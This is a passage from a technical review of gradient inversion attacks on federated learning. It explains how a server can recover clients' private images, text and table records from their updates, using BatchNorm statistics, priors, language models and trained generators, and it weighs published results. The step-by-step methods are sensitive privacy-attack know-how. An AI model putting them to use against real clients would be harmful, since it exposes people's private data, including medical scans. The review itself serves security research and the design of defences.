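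Even the weaker attacker in these tests eventually got the combined running averages. Huang and colleagues assumed that clients keep their own averages private during training but release the combined ones at the end, so a server could save the updates and attack them later. But *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (2021) points out that an attacker has to recompute such averages over the whole data distribution whenever the model's parameters change. Averages from the end of training describe the final model's features, so they may fit an update from an early round badly.

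### Recovering the statistics from running averages

A server can get the exact statistics only if clients report something about them. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* notes that not every federated learning framework has clients do this, which is partly why Du and colleagues placed the statistics at Level 4.

Clients have a good reason to send them, though. The shared model needs stored averages to run in inference mode, and one client's averages reflect only that client's data. *Hybrid Batch Normalisation* (2025) describes the difficulty of obtaining good global statistics during training when clients hold different kinds of data. One solution is to combine the clients' averages. *Overcoming the Challenges of Batch Normalization in Federated Learning* (2024) shows how to do this so that the result equals the running averages ordinary BatchNorm would have computed with all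 the data in one place. If the server combines the averages and receives each client's unencrypted, it can use them in an attack.

Valadi and colleagues worked out how to recover the private batch's statistics from such averages. The server knows the old stored mean, because it sent that value out with the model, and it receives the new one from the client. Rearranging the update rule gives

batch mean = (new − (1 − ρ) · old) / ρ

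With a momentum of 0.1, the batch statistic is 10 × new − 9 × old. If the average moved from 0.50 to 0.53, the batch mean was 5.3 − 4.5 = 0.80, which is the true value in the example above. The variance needs one more correction because, for a channel with n values, the usual software divides by n − 1 when it stores the variance and by n when it normalizes.

Earlier attacks used the client's new running average, 0.53 in this case, as the reference value. That average gives a weight of nine tenths to the value the server itself broadcast earlier. The calculation recovers the exact batch statistics from the same two messages if the server knows the momentum and the client took only one step. It also multiplies any error in the reported average by ten, so the result is less accurate if the client rounds its averages or adds noise to them.

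### What blocks the recovery

The calculation fails when the client takes several local steps before reporting. Suppose the client in the example trains on a second batch with a mean of 0.60. Its stored mean goes from 0.50 to 0.53 and then to 0.537, and it reports only the last value. The formula now gives 0.87, which is higher than either batch's mean. A server that knows the client took two steps can correct for this, but it recovers only a weighted average of the two batch means, about 0.69. The client's parameters also changed between the steps, so the two means describe features from slightly different networks.

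Clients can also keep their BatchNorm statistics local, as in FedBN, so the server never sees them. Huang and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement, which keeps the BatchNorm layers because they make the attack harder but doesn't share the private batch's statistics.

The third option is to use a different normalization layer, such as LayerNorm, which is common in transformers. LayerNorm normalizes each sample separately and keeps no running averages, so the client has no batch statistics to send. Valadi and colleagues estimated typical values for such layers by running other images through the model, but those values describe the other images rather than the private ones.

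Whether replacing BatchNorm protects clients depends on the substitute. Some networks normalize with the same fixed numbers for every batch. Huang and colleagues note that it is then realistic to assume the attacker knows the normalization. The server has these numbers as part of the model, so it can normalize its guess just as the client did without needing any private information.

### Attacks that put the client in inference mode

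Some published attacks avoid the problem by having the client compute its gradient in inference mode. Wang and colleagues (*More Than Enough Is Too Much*) discovered this when they added ResNets to their own federated learning software and got much worse reconstructions than the original code for Geiping's attack. They traced the difference to one setting in that code that switched the client's model to inference mode before computing the gradient. They report the same setting in the implementation of *See through Gradients* and in the Fishing attack, in which an active server alters the model's parameters.

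Wang and colleagues then reran Geiping's attack on CIFAR-100 with the client in training mode. It failed completely on untrained ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 models, even when the client had a single image and took one step. A new network starts with stored means of 0 and stored variances of 1, so in inference mode its BatchNorm layers leave the features almost unchanged. In training mode, they normalize the features using the mean and variance of the private batch.

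The gap was much smaller on pretrained models with a test accuracy above 60%. The stored averages in these models already resemble those of a typical batch, so the two modes behave similarly. In training mode, the attack on these models recovered a red round object from one picture, and a four-legged animal and something like a cup or jar from a set of eight. These conditions were still easy for the attacker because each client had very few pictures.

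Two years earlier, *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) had also criticized Geiping's attack for assuming fixed statistics. Huang and colleagues instead say that the same code gives the attacker the private batch's statistics. Under either description, the attacker normalizes its guess with exactly the numbers the client used, which a server normally couldn't do when the client is in training mode.

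The inference-mode version is an assumption about how the client trains. If a client does train this way, the server needs no leak, because the stored averages are part of the model it sent out. This sometimes happens in practice. Valadi and colleagues point out that developers conventionally fine-tune two well-known object detectors, RetinaNet and DETR, with frozen BatchNorm statistics. A risk assessment has to check which mode clients use, because most networks with BatchNorm are normally trained in training mode, and results from inference mode overstate the risk for them.

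### ResNet-18 with shared and withheld statistics

Valadi and colleagues attacked two versions of ResNet-18 with the client in training mode. The pre-activation version puts normalization and the ReLU activation before each convolution, and the post-activation version, the original design, puts them after. Both have the same depth, width and capacity.

For each version, they compared three sources of reference statistics for the penalty. The scores are SSIM (higher is better).

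| Reference statistics | Does the client share its running averages? | Pre-activation | Post-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values, calculated from the running averages | Yes | 0.054 | 0.041 |
| Estimates from other pictures | No | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| The running averages themselves, as in earlier attacks | Yes | 0.030 | 0.013 |

When the client shared its averages, calculating the exact values raised the pre-activation score from 0.030 to 0.054. When the client withheld them, the score dropped from 0.054 to 0.040. An attacker without the averages still did better than earlier attacks that had them, probably because nine tenths of a raw running average is old information.

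The score of 0.040 favors the attacker, as Valadi and colleagues acknowledge. They tried several batches of other pictures and kept the one that gave the best reconstruction. A real server couldn't choose a batch this way because it doesn't have the private picture to compare the results with.

All six SSIM scores are very low, but Valadi and colleagues found recognizable structure in the pre-activation reconstructions and none in the post-activation ones. The scores alone would not show this, because the best post-activation score, 0.041, is slightly above two of the pre-activation scores. The conclusion about ResNet-18 therefore depends on the researchers' visual judgement, and the differences in SSIM are weak evidence of how much the statistics help an attacker.

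By that judgement, the position of the batch normalization layers mattered more than access to the statistics. The attack failed on the post-activation network even with exact statistics, but recovered some structure from the pre-activation network without any shared averages. The post-activation network became vulnerable, however, when the client trained in inference mode.

### Medical images

Hospitals are clients that might plausibly share these statistics, because they may want one model that every site can use, and such a model needs stored averages. Hatamizadeh and colleagues simulated this case with chest X-rays and colour photographs of the retina. In each round, every client fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 in training mode for one pass over its data, then sent its updated parameters and running averages to the server.

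The attack initialized its copy of the network with the server's current model and the client's updated batch normalization averages, and used the statistics penalty. It started from an average image instead of random noise. For the X-rays, this image was the average of a different public collection.

Only one of the nine clients leaked its data. It had a single picture and trained on it for one step. The others had between 8 and 512 pictures and used batches of four or eight, and the attack's reconstructions were less similar to their private pictures than its starting picture was. One of these clients also took just one step, on a batch of eight, so averaging over a small batch was enough to defeat this attack even without extra steps. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that extra steps made the attack harder still, because the server's estimates of the statistics became less accurate.

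The attack on the client with one picture depended on the statistics. Geiping's attack, which doesn't account for the updated averages, failed on that client. Hatamizadeh and colleagues conclude that their own attack would also fail if clients didn't send the statistics, and they suggest using FedBN to avoid sending them. But the hospitals would then have personalized models instead of a common one, so they have a practical reason to keep sharing the statistics.

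Valadi and colleagues object that these reconstructions rely heavily on structural knowledge specific to medical images, which does not transfer easily to everyday photographs. Chest X-rays all have roughly the same layout, so an average X-ray is already a good first guess. Its SSIM with the private picture was 0.37 before the attack began, though Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that a picture with an SSIM of about 0.5 can still be unrecognizable. Without the average X-ray, the reconstruction lost what they call "anatomical coherence". Late in training, attacks on clients with more data also produced pictures that looked like real X-rays but matched none of the private ones.

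The objection is weaker for the client with one picture. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared the reconstruction of that picture with all the clients' training and validation pictures, using another network's features to measure similarity, and the comparison correctly identified the picture the client had trained on. The starting picture, an average of other people's X-rays, may explain much of the reconstruction's realistic appearance, but it contains nothing specific to that patient, so the information that identified the picture must have come from the client's update.

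## General knowledge of what images, text and tables look like

The average X-ray in that attack came from pictures that resembled the patients' own, but an attacker can also use knowledge that holds for almost any data of the same type. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, English words appear only in certain orders, and each person in a table has exactly one marital status. None of this knowledge requires data from the clients or from people like them.

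Du and colleagues therefore place such priors at Level 1. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, go further and rate attacks that search for the picture directly as having no "extra reliance". That rating is too generous, because these attacks include *See through Gradients*, which uses a BatchNorm penalty, and because Guo and colleagues assume the attacker can obtain the labels.

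### Total variation

The usual prior for images is total variation. In its simplest form, which *TRIGS* (2023) uses to make pictures generated from a network look natural, it adds up the absolute differences between each pixel and its neighbours to the left and above:

TV(x) = Σ |x(i, j) − x(i, j−1)| + |x(i, j) − x(i−1, j)|

Here x(i, j) is the value of the pixel in row i and column j. A colour picture has one such sum for each colour channel.

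The two patches below contain the same nine pixel values in different places.

| Row | Smooth patch | Noisy patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 |

Each row of the smooth patch has two differences of 0.3, and the values don't change down the columns, so its total variation is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. In the noisy patch, the horizontal differences add up to 2.4 and the vertical ones to 2.7, so its total variation is 5.1.

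Gradient matching adds a penalty, α times the total variation, to the distance between the gradients. The centre pixel of the noisy patch is 0.8, and all four of its neighbours are darker. Lowering it by 0.1 reduces the total variation by 0.4, so with α = 0.01 the penalty falls by 0.004. The optimizer will darken the pixel unless this increases the gradient distance by more than 0.004. The same change to the centre of the smooth patch would raise the total variation by 0.2 and the penalty by 0.002, which discourages the change.

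Too small an α leaves the picture noisy, while too large an α erases it, because a uniform grey square has a total variation of zero. Valadi and colleagues tried values from 0.000001 to 0.1 and kept the settings that gave the highest SSIM. A real server can't compute SSIM without the private picture, but it could tune α on public pictures, whose gradients it can compute itself.

The absolute form treats gradual and sudden changes alike. A patch with rows of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 also scores 1.8, despite its sharp edge. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* gives a version that squares the differences. This version scores 0.54 for the gradual patch and 1.08 for the one with the edge, so it blurs edges more. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), which reconstructed pictures from a network's internal features, found that the standard form left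 isolated "spikes", and gave up some sharpness to remove them. Either version suits photographs better than, say, a scanned page of small print, which is full of genuine sharp edges.

Geiping and colleagues compared their attack with the 2019 method. The scores are average PSNR in decibels over 100 CIFAR-10 pictures (higher is better).

| Network | Squared distance, no prior | Cosine distance and total variation |
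|---|---|---|
| Small smooth network, untrained | 46.25 | 18.00 |
| Small smooth network, trained | 13.24 | 18.08 |
| ResNet, untrained | 10.29 | 19.83 |
| ResNet, trained | 6.90 | 13.95 |

The newer attack was better in three of the four cases, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of total variation, because Geiping and colleagues also changed the distance and the optimizer and limited pixels to values between 0 and 1. In the first row, the older attack recovered the pictures almost perfectly without any prior.

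### Weighing the gradient against the prior

*Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) derives the best possible attack. It treats the private data x as a random draw from a distribution p(x), which describes how plausible each candidate was before the attacker saw the gradient. The client may add noise as a defence, so the same data can produce different gradients. The probability that data x would produce the observed gradient g is p(g | x).

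The attacker fails if its guess is farther than some distance δ from the private data. To fail as rarely as possible, it should pick the guess with the most probability within that distance, given the gradient. Bayes' rule gives this probability:

p(x | g) = p(g | x) · p(x) / p(g)

The denominator is the same for every candidate. When δ is very small, the best reconstruction is therefore the x that maximizes

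log p(g | x) + log p(x)

The first term measures how well the candidate explains the gradient, and the second measures how plausible the candidate was beforehand. Suppose a speckled picture has a p(g | x) of 0.9 and a prior plausibility of 0.001, while a smooth picture has values of 0.3 and 0.010. The products are 0.0009 and 0.0030, so the smooth picture is the better guess even though it explains the gradient less well.

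If the client adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then log p(g | x) is a constant minus ‖∇L(x, y) − g‖² / 2σ². Multiplying the whole expression by −2σ² turns the task into minimizing

‖∇L(x, y) − g‖² + 2σ² · (−log p(x))

This is the gradient matching formula with −log p(x) as the regularizer R and 2σ² as its weight α. The prior should therefore have more weight when the gradient is noisier, and doubling σ quadruples that weight. Without noise, the prior is needed only to choose between inputs that give exactly the same gradient. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* notes that such "twin data" can exist even when the model is large.

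Balunović and colleagues show that three earlier attacks correspond to particular choices of the two distributions.

| Attack | Implied prior p(x) | Implied noise model p(g given x) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2019 | Uniform: static is as plausible as a photograph | Gaussian |
| Geiping and colleagues, 2020 | Total variation | Depends only on the angle between the gradients |
| *See through Gradients*, 2021 | Total variation, a Gaussian on pixel values, and the BatchNorm penalty | Gaussian |

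They then tested how much an attacker gains from the right noise model, using single pictures from CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits). When clients only added Gaussian or Laplacian noise, a standard distance matched the noise, and the new attack did no better. When clients also set a random half of the gradient's entries to zero, none of the standard distances fitted, and the attacker who knew the defence beat the best of them by 1.7 to 3.1 decibels. A server that supplies the clients' software would probably know the defence.

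There is less evidence about priors because nobody can write down the distribution p(x) for photographs, and every attack in that comparison used total variation instead. Balunović and colleagues tested a correct prior only on synthetic inputs, each made of 20 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The attack with the correct prior and noise model came closest to the private input. On digits, they also added a penalty for pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1, which they called "very effective". It raised PSNR by 0.12 to 0.50 decibels, which reduces the squared error by only 3% to 11%.

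An attack that is right most often across a population can still be wrong about unusual people. A rare record has a low p(x), so the prior pulls the guess towards something more typical. Geiping and colleagues saw a similar effect from the shared model itself, where reconstructions from a trained network drifted towards typical features of the class, such as bluer feathers on a capercaillie (a large grouse).

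### Language models as priors for text

Gradient matching on text often recovers the right words in the wrong order. "Weather is nice" and "nice weather is" can produce very similar gradients, but only the first is normal English. *LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov et al., 2022) uses GPT-2, a public language model, to tell such sentences apart.

GPT-2 gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) based on the tokens before it. LAMP scores a sentence of n tokens by the average surprise:

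L_lm = −(1/n) · Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

The attack first adjusts the word embeddings for 75 steps to bring the dummy gradient closer to the client's. It then tries 200 rearrangements, each of which swaps two tokens, moves one token, moves a run of tokens, or moves the beginning of the sentence to the end. It keeps a rearrangement if the gradient distance plus a weighted L_lm goes down. It repeats this cycle up to 30 times.

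Balunović and colleagues ran LAMP, with and without the language model, against a BERT model that clients were training to classify sentences. The table gives ROUGE scores, which measure the overlap between the recovered and private text in single words and in pairs of adjacent words.

| Private sentences | Typical length | Single words, with and without GPT-2 | Word pairs, with and without GPT-2 |
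|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from language textbooks | 5–9 words | 89.6 and 86.7 | 51.9 and 26.6 |
| Short film reviews | 3–13 words | 88.8 and 82.6 | 56.9 and 37.0 |
| Longer film reviews | 14–27 words | 64.7 and 64.0 | 16.3 and 9.9 |

GPT-2 improves word order a lot but word choice only a little, as expected, since it only ranks rearrangements of the same tokens and so can't correct a wrong word. For example, LAMP recovered the review "i also believe that resident evil is not it" as "i also believe that resident resident resident evil not it".

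The gain also depends on how much the gradient has already narrowed the search. GPT-2 adds 6.4 points on word pairs for the longer reviews and 25.3 for the textbook sentences. The best version of LAMP scores 21.8 on word pairs with batches of four textbook sentences.

LAMP also assumes that the attacker knows the labels and the length of each sentence. An attacker who didn't could try every combination of labels if the batch were small and there were only two classes, and could run the attack once for each possible length. The version of GPT-2 in these tests also splits text into the same tokens as BERT. Finding a compatible public model could take some work, but the server already has the tokenizer of the model it sends to clients.

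A language model is much easier to get than a matching set of medical images. Anyone can download a model, and the same model can rank sentences from thousands of clients because they share a language. Medical data are scarce, as Fan and colleagues noted, and a useful collection of scans has to match the body part, the type of scanner and often the disease. The language model in LAMP also has a simple task, which is to recognize likely word orders. The advantage would be smaller for text unlike any public text, such as clinical notes full of local abbreviations.

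Fluent output can still be wrong in important details. Du and colleagues point out that changing "mat" to "hat" in a sentence about a cat alters one letter but changes the meaning. The error would barely lower the ROUGE score, and a language model might assign the incorrect sentence a higher probability if the wrong word is more common. They also note that text attacks mostly target classifiers, whereas federated language models mainly learn to generate text.

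Newer text attacks rely less on language models. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) looks for embeddings that fit the algebraic structure of the gradients in a transformer's attention layers. It recovered about 60% of single words from batches of up to 16 sequences on a model that, like BERT, reads the whole text at once. *SOMP* (2026) also uses the gradient's structure, and describes earlier attacks as degrading most on long texts and large batches. This is consistent with LAMP's results, where the language model helped least with the longest sentences.

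### Column types in tables

A row in a table usually mixes numbers, such as age, with categories, such as occupation. A neural network receives each category as a group of entries, with a 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Plain gradient matching doesn't enforce this format, so it may produce values like (0.6, 0.7, −0.2), which don't correspond to any record.

*TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) applies the softmax function to each group during the search. If the optimizer sets three underlying values to (2.0, 0.5, 0.1), for instance, softmax turns them into (0.73, 0.16, 0.11), which are all positive and add up to 1. At the end, the attack takes the largest entry as the category. It also runs the search many times from different starting points, matches up the rows across runs, and takes the median of each value.

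The server normally knows which entries form a group, because a model's designers have to fix the input format before training. Vero and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker recover US census records, using an untrained network and known labels. They report the percentage of values recovered, counting a number as recovered if it is close enough to the original.

| Attack | Batch of 8 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 128 |
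|---|---|---|---|
| TabLeak | 95.2 | 79.3 | 71.4 |
| TabLeak without softmax | 91.3 | 70.8 | 65.2 |
| TabLeak without combining runs | 92.5 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| Geiping's attack, without image priors | 91.1 | 66.6 | 59.5 |
| Random guessing from how common each value is | 53.9 | 58.0 | 61.2 |

At a batch size of 32, softmax accounts for 8.5 points and combining the runs accounts for 5.0. At a batch size of 128, Geiping's attack does no better than random guessing, while TabLeak is still about ten points above random guessing. The random guesses themselves rely on a strong prior, the frequency of every value in the dataset, which a server usually wouldn't have.

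Numbers, which softmax doesn't constrain, were harder to recover than categories, by up to 30 percentage points at the same batch size. An attacker could add limits, such as an age between 0 and 120, to rule out impossible records, as the limits did in the first section's two-sample example. The small gain from limiting pixel values suggests that this would help less than knowing the categories, though a result on digits may not carry over exactly to tables.

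Attackers also have more trouble judging their results on tables. People can usually tell a photograph from noise, but almost any combination of age, occupation and income looks possible. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this difficulty has contributed to the impression that tables are less vulnerable.

Vero and colleagues get around the problem by checking how well the separate runs agree. In batches of 128, 94.3% of the categories were correct in the quarter with the most agreement, compared with 62.8% in the quarter with the least. For numbers, the figures were 93.5% and 42.2%. An attacker can measure this agreement without seeing the private data, so an average accuracy of 71.4% understates the risk to the values recovered with confidence.

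### When the gradient carries little signal

A prior adds little if the gradient already determines the data. For example, the passive attack in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* recovers 94% to 100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 pictures by calculation. If the gradient contains almost no information about the data, a prior can only produce a typical example.

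TabLeak did no better than random guessing when clients added noise to their gradients. With a noise level of 0.01, its accuracy on batches of 32 fell from 79.3% to 58.0%, the same as random guessing, while the trained model lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. With ten times as much noise, TabLeak's accuracy fell to 41.3%. It also failed on a linear model without any noise, where its accuracy was 44.5%. The attacker knew the column types in every case. An attacker who also knew how common each value is could have stayed near 58% by guessing common values, but those guesses would reveal nothing about the particular client.

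Valadi and colleagues looked for the same limit in modern image networks. They started the search from the private picture itself, with varying amounts of random noise added, instead of giving the attacker a prior. They used CIFAR-10 pictures and adapted each network to their small size. If the gradient contains usable information, the search should remove the noise and move towards the private picture.

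On Swin-T, a transformer that was already vulnerable, the attack produced accurate pictures from every starting point. On ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, it recovered recognizable content only when the starting image already had about 40% or more of its pixels correct. From noisier starts, it produced blurs or patterns with roughly the right colours. On ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-T, the search sometimes made the picture worse while bringing its gradient closer to the client's.

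Some of the improvement may not have come from the gradient. The attack included total variation, which removes random noise from a picture even without the gradient, and Valadi and colleagues think this smoothing probably explains much of the benefit of better starting points. Running the attack with total variation but no gradient would separate the two effects.

Valadi and colleagues conclude that priors mainly stabilize the search and can't make up for information missing from the gradient. Their experiment supports this only in part. A noisy copy of the private picture contains details about that picture that no general prior could provide, and they describe the setting as deliberately optimistic. An attack that fails even with this much help is unlikely to succeed with total variation alone.

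A starting point is weaker than a prior in one respect, because it affects only where the search begins. The optimizer can then move away from it, as it did on ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-T. In the Bayesian account, a prior applies at every step and changes which image has the best score. An image generator trained on similar data might rule out the blurs and patterns that these attacks produced.

The searches that moved away from the private picture also don't prove that the gradient lacked information. If the attacker can repeat the client's calculation, the private picture matches its own gradient exactly, so the worse pictures matched better than the noisy start but no better than the private picture. The optimizer may have failed to find the private picture, which is how Fan and colleagues explain most failures of gradient matching. Distinguishing a poor search from missing information would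 require finding clearly different pictures whose gradients match the client's as well as the private picture's does.

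## Auxiliary datasets and trained generators

Total variation favours any smooth picture. An attacker with a collection of pictures like the client's can use more specific regularities, such as where the eyes are in a portrait. There are three main ways to use such an auxiliary dataset. The attacker can train an image generator and search the pictures it can produce, train a network that turns gradients directly into pictures, or train a denoiser that cleans up another attack's rough output. (Servers that alter the model also use auxiliary data, but the server in these attacks is honest-but-curious.)

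### Searching a generator's pictures

An image generator G is a network that turns a short list of random numbers, called a latent vector z, into a picture. Most generators in these attacks are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by competing with a second network that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. The attacker adjusts z instead of the pixels, and minimizes

D(∇L(G(z), y), g) + λ · R(z)

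The reconstruction is G(z) for the best z. R penalizes latent vectors unlike the random ones used in training, because such vectors tend to produce unrealistic pictures, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) still describes the attack this way, with a generator trained on public data.

The search is easier because z contains far fewer numbers than the picture. Suppose the private data are pairs of numbers, as in the earlier examples, and a generator has learned from other pairs that the two values add up to 5, so it computes G(z) = (z, 5 − z). If the private sample is (2, 3), the attacker only has to find z = 2. But no value of z produces (2, 4), and the closest pair the generator can produce is (1.5, 3.5). For that sample, the attacker would have done better without the generator, because dividing the gradients of a single neuron gives (2, 4) exactly.

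Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage*, used this approach against clients that add noise to their gradients or remove parts of them. Their attack, GGL, has four steps:

1. Infer the label from the gradient with the sign rule.
2. Estimate how the client altered the gradient, such as what share of the entries it set to zero, and alter each dummy gradient the same way.
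3. Search for z with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries a group of candidates and draws the next group from around the best ones.
4. Feed the best z into the generator, along with the label if the generator accepts one.

Li and colleagues tested GGL on gradients computed from single images with an untrained ResNet-18. For small portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, they trained a generator on 162,000 other photos from the same collection. For ImageNet, they used BigGAN, a public generator trained on ImageNet. Across four defences, GGL's average LPIPS on the portraits was between 0.16 and 0.26, compared with 0.30 to 0.83 for Geiping's attack. On ImageNet, it was between 0.52 and 0.59, compared with 0.75 to 0.88 for Geiping's. GGL did not recover the exact faces, but it matched the person's gender, hair, skin colour and head position, as well as the background colour.

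*GIFD* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tries to recover the actual picture by also searching inside the generator. A generator builds a picture in stages, and the features passed between stages contain more numbers than z does, so adjusting them directly can produce more pictures than adjusting z alone. GIFD first finds the best z, then adjusts the features after the first stage, then those after the second, and so on. It keeps each set of features within a fixed distance of its starting values so that the pictures stay realistic. It then returns whichever stage's picture has the gradient closest to the client's.

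Fang and colleagues compared GIFD with four other attacks on single 64 × 64 pictures from ImageNet and FFHQ, a public collection of face photos. GIAS, the attack from *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, searches for z and then adjusts the generator's parameters for each picture. None of the attacks had BatchNorm statistics.

| Attack | ImageNet PSNR | ImageNet LPIPS | FFHQ PSNR | FFHQ LPIPS |
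|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping's attack, no generator | 17.08 | 0.308 | 15.35 | 0.417 |
| *See through Gradients*, no generator | 16.51 | 0.330 | 14.95 | 0.450 |
| GGL | 13.39 | 0.368 | 15.13 | 0.201 |
| GIAS | 17.49 | 0.254 | 20.18 | 0.127 |
| GIFD | 20.05 | 0.156 | 21.34 | 0.102 |

The generator helped more with faces, which vary less than ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object. On ImageNet, searching only for z gave worse results than using no generator. GIFD's lead over Geiping's attack also shrank as batches grew, from 3.2 decibels on single ImageNet pictures to 1.7 on batches of 32. On those batches GIFD scored only 13.8 decibels, even though no label appeared twice in a batch.

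### Training a network to invert gradients

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, avoid the search altogether. The server can use its own data to produce as many examples of gradients with known inputs as it likes. The attack, LTI, works as follows:

1. Take a batch from the auxiliary dataset and compute its gradient with the shared model.
2. Apply the client's defence, if it uses one.
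3. Train a second network to predict the batch from the gradient, and repeat with other batches.
4. Feed the client's gradient into the trained network.

A batch has no natural order, so the training loss compares the predictions with the true samples in whichever order fits best. For large models, LTI shortens the input by randomly assigning the gradient's entries to groups and summing each group.

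Wu and colleagues used the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as auxiliary data and attacked 1,000 of the test images. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel (lower is better) for single images and a small network with 15,000 parameters.

| Client's defence | Geiping's attack | GIAS | LTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sends only the sign of each entry | 0.116 | 0.091 | 0.014 |
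| Removes the smallest 99% of entries | 0.138 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| Adds noise | 0.150 | 0.124 | 0.012 |

GIAS performed better without a defence, but LTI performed much better when a defence altered the gradients because it was trained on gradients altered in the same way, which requires the attacker to know the defence.

LTI did nearly as well with 5,000 auxiliary pictures as with 50,000, and with 500 it still beat the other two attacks whenever the client used a defence. In another test, the private pictures came from five of CIFAR-10's classes and most of the auxiliary pictures came from the other five. LTI beat the other attacks against defended gradients when as few as 250 of the auxiliary pictures came from the same classes as the private ones.

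LTI's error was very high when the auxiliary data included no pictures of the right classes. Wu and colleagues added randomly generated pictures with the same balance of coarse and fine detail as the auxiliary pictures. Without a defence, this reduced the error to 0.015, which was still almost four times the error with matching data.

Attacks on text needed even less auxiliary information. Wu and colleagues replaced the auxiliary sentences with strings of random words, drawn according to how often each word occurs. For a classifier trained on example sentences from language textbooks, LTI recovered 61.9% of the tokens after training on 8,551 real sentences and 52.0% after training on random words. An earlier attack, TAG, recovered 8.4%. For a model that predicts the next word of Wikipedia articles, random words worked slightly better (91.1%) than real text (89.6%). These are easy cases, because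 each gradient came from a single sentence or a passage of 16 tokens. However, rough word frequencies are available for any widely written language.

Wu and colleagues also tested images only in easy cases, with batches of no more than four small pictures. Guo and colleagues found that LTI gets worse with larger batches, higher resolutions and more complex networks, though how far the model has been trained makes little difference. They call its performance unsatisfactory even when the auxiliary data match the client's.

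### Cleaning up a rough reconstruction

Attacks on large batches often return noisy versions of the private pictures. *GUIDE* trains a denoiser for the specific kind of noise that one attack produces:

1. Compute the update that a client would send for a batch of auxiliary pictures.
2. Run an existing attack on that update and save the rough reconstructions.
3. Pair each rough reconstruction with its original, and train a denoiser to turn the first into the second.
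4. Run the same attack on the client's update and pass the results through the denoiser.

The main denoiser is a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in many small steps. Diffusion models can also create the picture from scratch. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) does this by guiding the denoising steps with the client's gradient. It notes that attacks with GANs or diffusion models require training data distributed like the private pictures.

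GUIDE used about 106,000 pairs of rough and original pictures in each of two experiments. In the first, it improved the Cocktail Party Attack, which separates the mixed contributions of a batch in a fully connected layer. The auxiliary pictures came from ImageNet's validation set and the private ones from its test set. One picture could supply several pairs, from different stages of the attack. In the second, it improved the ROG attack on FedAvg clients that took five local steps on 16 face photos. The auxiliary faces came from VGGFace2, a collection of celebrity photos, and the private faces either from other people in VGGFace2 or from FFHQ.

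Besides PSNR and LPIPS, the comparison uses DreamSim, a newer measure trained on human judgements of features such as pose and shape. Lower DreamSim scores are better. Each cell gives the score without GUIDE, then with it.

| Private pictures | PSNR | LPIPS | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, batches of 256 | 12.35, 14.78 | 0.48, 0.54 | 0.60, 0.44 |
| VGGFace2, 16 faces | 17.78, 19.50 | 0.51, 0.40 | 0.56, 0.30 |
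| FFHQ, 16 faces | 16.92, 18.35 | 0.55, 0.42 | 0.54, 0.37 |

For faces, GUIDE improved every score over ROG's own restoration network, so these gains come from tailoring the denoiser to the attack. For ImageNet, DreamSim improved but LPIPS got worse. GUIDE argues that LPIPS is a poor measure of privacy leakage here, because the pictures made without GUIDE don't look closer to the originals. That may be right, but DreamSim rewards the right pose and shape, so it can also give a good score to a picture that merely shows something similar.

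GUIDE's denoiser can improve a reconstruction only if the attack has already recovered some of the image. When clients added moderate noise to their gradients, the Cocktail Party Attack stopped producing recognizable images, and applying GUIDE slightly lowered PSNR, from 10.95 to 10.37 decibels.

### Similar content and the actual picture

An attacker can usually tell when a pixel search has failed because it returns noise, but a search through a generator returns a sharp picture even if the gradient contains no useful information.

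Guo and colleagues ran GGL on ImageNet with random noise in place of the client's gradient. Given the correct label, the attack still produced realistic pictures of the right kind of object. BigGAN takes the label as an input, so an attacker who knows that the private picture shows a particular breed of dog can generate a realistic picture of that breed without the gradient. Guo and colleagues conclude that attacks of this type recover only the general content of a picture and pose little threat.

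This conclusion may not hold for Li and colleagues' portraits. Their only label was gender, which doesn't determine head position or background colour. If the reconstructions matched the originals on these features more often than chance, the information came from the gradient. A portrait with the right hair, skin colour and pose reveals something about the person even if the face is wrong. Li and colleagues show examples of such matches but don't count them. Repeating Guo's random-noise test on portraits would show how often they happen by chance.

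Similarity scores don't always separate the two cases either. When clients added heavy noise, GGL scored 14.9 decibels on FFHQ, ahead of GIFD's 13.7. Fang and colleagues attribute this to GGL's well-formed faces, which got fair scores although they were quite different from the private ones.

A real attacker has to judge its results by comparing gradients, but a better gradient match doesn't guarantee a picture closer to the original. Li and colleagues found that the picture with the best-matching gradient was not the one that looked most like the original. In Fang and colleagues' tests, searching too many of the generator's stages improved the gradient match but moved the picture further from the original. They chose where to stop by testing on separate pictures, as an attacker could do with auxiliary data.

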